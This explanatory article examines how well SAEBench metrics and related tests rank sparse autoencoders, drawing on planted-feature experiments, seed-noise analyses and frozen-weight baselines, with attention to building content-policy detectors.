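TPP tests whether removing one concept leaves others intact. Suppose a researcher trains separate probes for threats, spam, hate speech and home addresses, then zeroes the ten features that matter most to the threat probe. The threat probe's accuracy falls by 0.20, and the other probes' accuracies fall by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. The score for threats is 0.20 minus the average of the other three drops, or 0.16. The researcher repeats this for the other three concepts and averages the four scores.

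Both SCR and TPP depend on N, the number of features the researcher removes. Chanin treats 10 as the usual setting, while Karvonen and colleagues focus on 20 and report similar trends from 5 to 50.

### Activations with known features

The artificial activations come from *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. Each activation has 768 numbers. The two researchers chose 16,384 directions in this space, far more than could all be at right angles to one another. To produce an activation, a program decides which features are active, draws a strength c for each of them, and adds up their directions d and a constant b:

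a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b

About 34 features are active at a time, so nearly all the strengths are zero. Some features are active in a large share of the activations and others in about one in 2,000.

Real concepts overlap and include one another, and the planted features imitate this. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can be active only if its parent is, just as a text can't contain a death threat without containing a threat. Siblings are never active together.

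Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had only 4,096 features, about a quarter of the number planted, because a real model probably has more features than any SAE trained on it. He assumed the SAEs would learn roughly the most common planted features.

Chanin knew the planted directions, so he could measure how well each SAE had found them. He paired each SAE feature with a different planted feature, choosing the pairs to match as closely as possible, then averaged the absolute cosine similarity between the paired directions. Below, "true quality" means this average. He also used F1 to measure how accurately each SAE feature detects its planted partner. He counts an SAEBench metric as successful if it tracks either measure, which is a lenient standard.

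For comparison, he built a perfect SAE. Its directions are the 4,096 most common planted ones, and it returns their exact strengths.

### Tasks with one clause or several

In the simplest sparse probing task, a probe predicts whether one planted feature is active in an activation. In other tasks, it predicts whether a combination holds, for example whether features 12 and 123 are both active or feature 1,037 is. A policy concept with several clauses, such as "a threat that names a time or place", has the same form.

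In mixed combinations, the SAE has room for one of the features but not another. This is probably the usual case for a team with a policy, because an off-the-shelf SAE can have few features for a rare subject such as bioweapons.

Chanin ranked the 35 SAEs by each metric and by true quality, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means that the order is the same, 0 that the orders are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The columns give results for k = 1, 4 and 16 in sparse probing, and for N = 10, 100 and 500 in TPP and SCR:

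| Metric and task | Low setting | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combination | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, mixed combination | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing works reasonably well, including on the mixed combinations that most resemble a policy. TPP at its usual setting is useless for ranking these SAEs. Oddly, it tracks quality better (0.42) when the task concerns features that the SAEs have no room for. SCR with N = 500 is misleading, because the SAE with the highest score tends to be a bad one.

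At its usual setting, SCR has a correlation of 0.65, but it gave the perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. A metric can thus put ordinary SAEs in roughly the right order and still give a better one too low a score. The perfect SAE may have scored low because it represents the irrelevant cue with just one or two features, so removing ten also removes eight or nine others, some of which the probe may need.

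Chanin also tried three variants of the planted model, in which features were rarer, more common or more variable in strength. SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. He takes this as a sign that SCR is fragile, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. Even two unrelated rankings of five items typically have a correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative, so the range is weaker evidence of fragility than it looks.

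Chanin got better evidence from a real model by training four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and scoring them repeatedly during training. With N = 500, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, even though training presumably improves an SAE and most of the other metrics rose. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its usual setting. He advises researchers to stop using either metric.

### When nearly every SAE gets full marks

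Sparse probing has a different weakness. With k = 16, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 accuracy on single-feature tasks, although the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. These scores therefore can't distinguish an SAE that found the planted directions fairly well from one that found them badly.

This probably happens because a probe with 16 features can combine several features that each cover part of a concept. For example, an SAE might have no general feature for threats but separate ones for threats in English, threats in Spanish and threats in capital letters. A probe that adds them up would get nearly everything right. That is fine for a team that only wants a filter, but the high score would be poor evidence that the SAE has a clean feature for threats.

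Combinations are harder, so SAEs can differ more on them. That may be why sparse probing with k = 16 tracks true quality much better on combinations (0.87) than on single features (0.49). A team could therefore include some proxy tasks that require applying several clauses of the policy at once.

Some metrics also saturate sooner than others. In *SynthSAEBench*, dense probes for the 4,096 most common planted features had an average AUROC of 0.9999 and an accuracy of 0.9998. They still missed 3.2% of the cases in which a feature was active, and 2% of their positive predictions were wrong. These errors barely lower the scores because there are so many easy negatives, and the same would happen with a filter for rare violations.

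### How much a score changes with the random seed

Evaluating an SAE involves random choices, such as which examples to sample. A number called the seed determines these choices. Chanin evaluated one of Google's public SAEs five times with different seeds, so any change in its scores was noise:

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation, as % of score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
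| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Automatic feature descriptions | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 39% | 0.039 |

The last column gives the smallest reliable difference, which is about 3.9 times the standard deviation. Two equally good SAEs, each evaluated once, will differ in score by more than this only about 5% of the time. A gap between scores of 0.74 and 0.72 could easily be noise on the five datasets, but on the 113 it would be five times the smallest reliable difference. For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the average score.

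The larger suite is steadier mostly because it has more datasets, though its probes are also tuned more carefully. If the seed affects each dataset independently, using 113 datasets instead of five should divide the noise by √(113/5), or about 4.8, from 1.2% to 0.25%. Adding datasets reduces this kind of noise but not a flaw that many of them share.

Researchers often want to compare SAEs that differ in one small detail, so Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting. He trained each from three seeds and evaluated them with 34 scores. On nine scores, including SCR and TPP at their usual settings, a different SAE ranked first with each seed.

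If the winners were chosen at random, about 13 of the 34 scores would show the same pattern. Chanin points out that the count proves little by itself, so he relies on another analysis. For each score, he calculated how much of the variation came from the choice of SAE and how much came from the seed or the stage of training. The choice of SAE clearly mattered for only seven scores, including four basic measures such as reconstruction error and two scores from the 113-dataset suite. Even in that suite, with k = 1, the choice of SAE accounted for just 27% of the variation.

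The four SAEs may have been about equally good, in which case no metric should separate them. But a researcher who trained each one once and published the highest scorer as the best would often have been reporting a difference caused by the random seed.

### Scores from random features

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless SAE would get. Chanin gave an SAE random weights and adjusted it so that the usual number of features was active. With k = 5, its sparse probing accuracy was 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE. Chance is 0.5, so 0.744 alone might suggest that the random SAE had learned something, but a few of its 16,384 random directions will be loosely related to almost any concept. SCR and TPP fell to about zero for this SAE, so those two metrics can at least identify a useless one.

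Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used tougher baselines. They trained SAEs as usual but froze one part at its random starting values. Freezing the decoder fixes the features' directions, while freezing the encoder largely fixes which texts activate each feature. In a softer version, the decoder's directions could move slightly during training. Here are the results for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B:

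| | Fully trained | Decoder frozen | Decoder nearly frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

"Editing facts" measures whether changing a few features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

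Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing and 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic descriptions. The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and neither does well on both tests. In the paper's own significance tests, the fully trained SAEs also come out ahead in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing with k = 1 and in 20 of 30 on editing. The baselines aren't entirely random either, because the parts that weren't frozen were still trained.

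Still, the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if these scores mainly measured whether an SAE had found the model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

A team with a policy could easily run the same check. If five features from a trained SAE detect threats with an accuracy of 0.85 and five from a frozen one reach 0.80, the detector may be usable, but the team shouldn't tell moderators that it works because the SAE has learned the concept of a threat.

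### Interpretability, steering and reconstruction

Researchers sometimes assume that an SAE whose features are easy to describe will also be good for other purposes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for steering a model's output towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, scored the SAEs' interpretability with SAEBench, and had a language model judge the steered texts.

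The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of τ = 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs steers better in (1 + 0.298) / 2, or about 65%, of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When the team selected the best features for steering, the relationship disappeared.

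The way researchers choose and label features may be part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users had tagged with topics such as baseball. They looked for features whose activity matched a tag and labelled each feature with its tag. On several of the site's forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, although telling the model what to write about still worked better. They call this a partial rebuttal of earlier negative results. The result also suggests that a team with labelled examples should use them to choose its features instead of relying on published descriptions. However, topics like baseball are easier than policy concepts, and the method kept only the best matches.

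Neither study measured policy detection, and a filter doesn't need to steer the model. The studies mainly show that an SAE that scores well for one use may not score well for another.

Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure in Chanin's audit, but a steady measure can still be misleading. In *SynthSAEBench*, the design that explained the most variance was poor at finding the planted features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a further problem in real models. Some models produce a few enormous values at certain tokens, and as a result their activations vary almost entirely along one direction. An SAE can then look excellent just by reconstructing that direction. If the direction accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, then

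unexplained share of all variance = (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of variance outside one direction, 1 − w, is about 0.0011. The SAE fails to explain 33% of this variance, but that is only about 0.0004 of the total, so it still explains 99.96% overall.

The same direction distorts rankings of features by importance, meaning how much worse the model predicts text when a feature is set to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With this change, 73% to 99.5% of the top features in the affected models had a counterpart.

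This matters less for detection. With the remedy, average accuracy on four probing tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The problem was also much smaller in the study's two Gemma 2 models, which is reassuring because Google DeepMind's test and the 113-dataset study both used Gemma 2. A team should be more careful if it chooses an SAE for its high explained variance, or chooses features for their importance to the model.

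### What planted features can't show

Results on planted features depend on how researchers plant them. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, a top-k SAE found 99.9% of them, while three other designs found almost none. When some features were much more common than others, the top-k SAE found 43% and the others 7% to 9%. Yet on real activations, frozen versions of the top-k SAE did nearly as well as the trained one, so the researchers attribute its earlier success to the simplified setup.

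The two artificial setups also give different results for Matryoshka SAEs, which found the planted features best in *SynthSAEBench* but did about as well as two competitors in the other setup. Nobody knows which setup is closer to a real language model, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they are related. Some concepts may not be directions. Chanin's method also can't check the scores for automatic descriptions, which need real text, or for editing facts, which needs a real language model.

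A failure on planted features is therefore more informative than a success. *SynthSAEBench* generates exactly the kind of data that SAEs are designed for, so if a metric ranks SAEs wrongly there, we need a good explanation before trusting it elsewhere. Ranking them correctly on this data doesn't show that the metric will work on a real model such as Gemma.

Policy concepts are even less like planted features. A planted feature is either active or inactive, but even careful reviewers disagree about whether some messages fall under a policy. Chanin's example combinations join features with "and" and "or", but a policy that excludes reports of other people's threats also needs "not". The training and test activations come from the same generator, so the tasks don't include new languages, jailbreaks or datasets in which only the harmless texts contain question marks. Even a perfect ranking of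 SAEs would not show whether a dense probe does better than all of them.

A team could get somewhat closer by planting features in text. It could write messages that contain every combination of a threat, a time, a place and reported speech, and label them according to the policy. It would then know why each message is or isn't a violation, and could see which clause a detector gets wrong. The messages would still be in the team's own words, so the team would also need some real ones.
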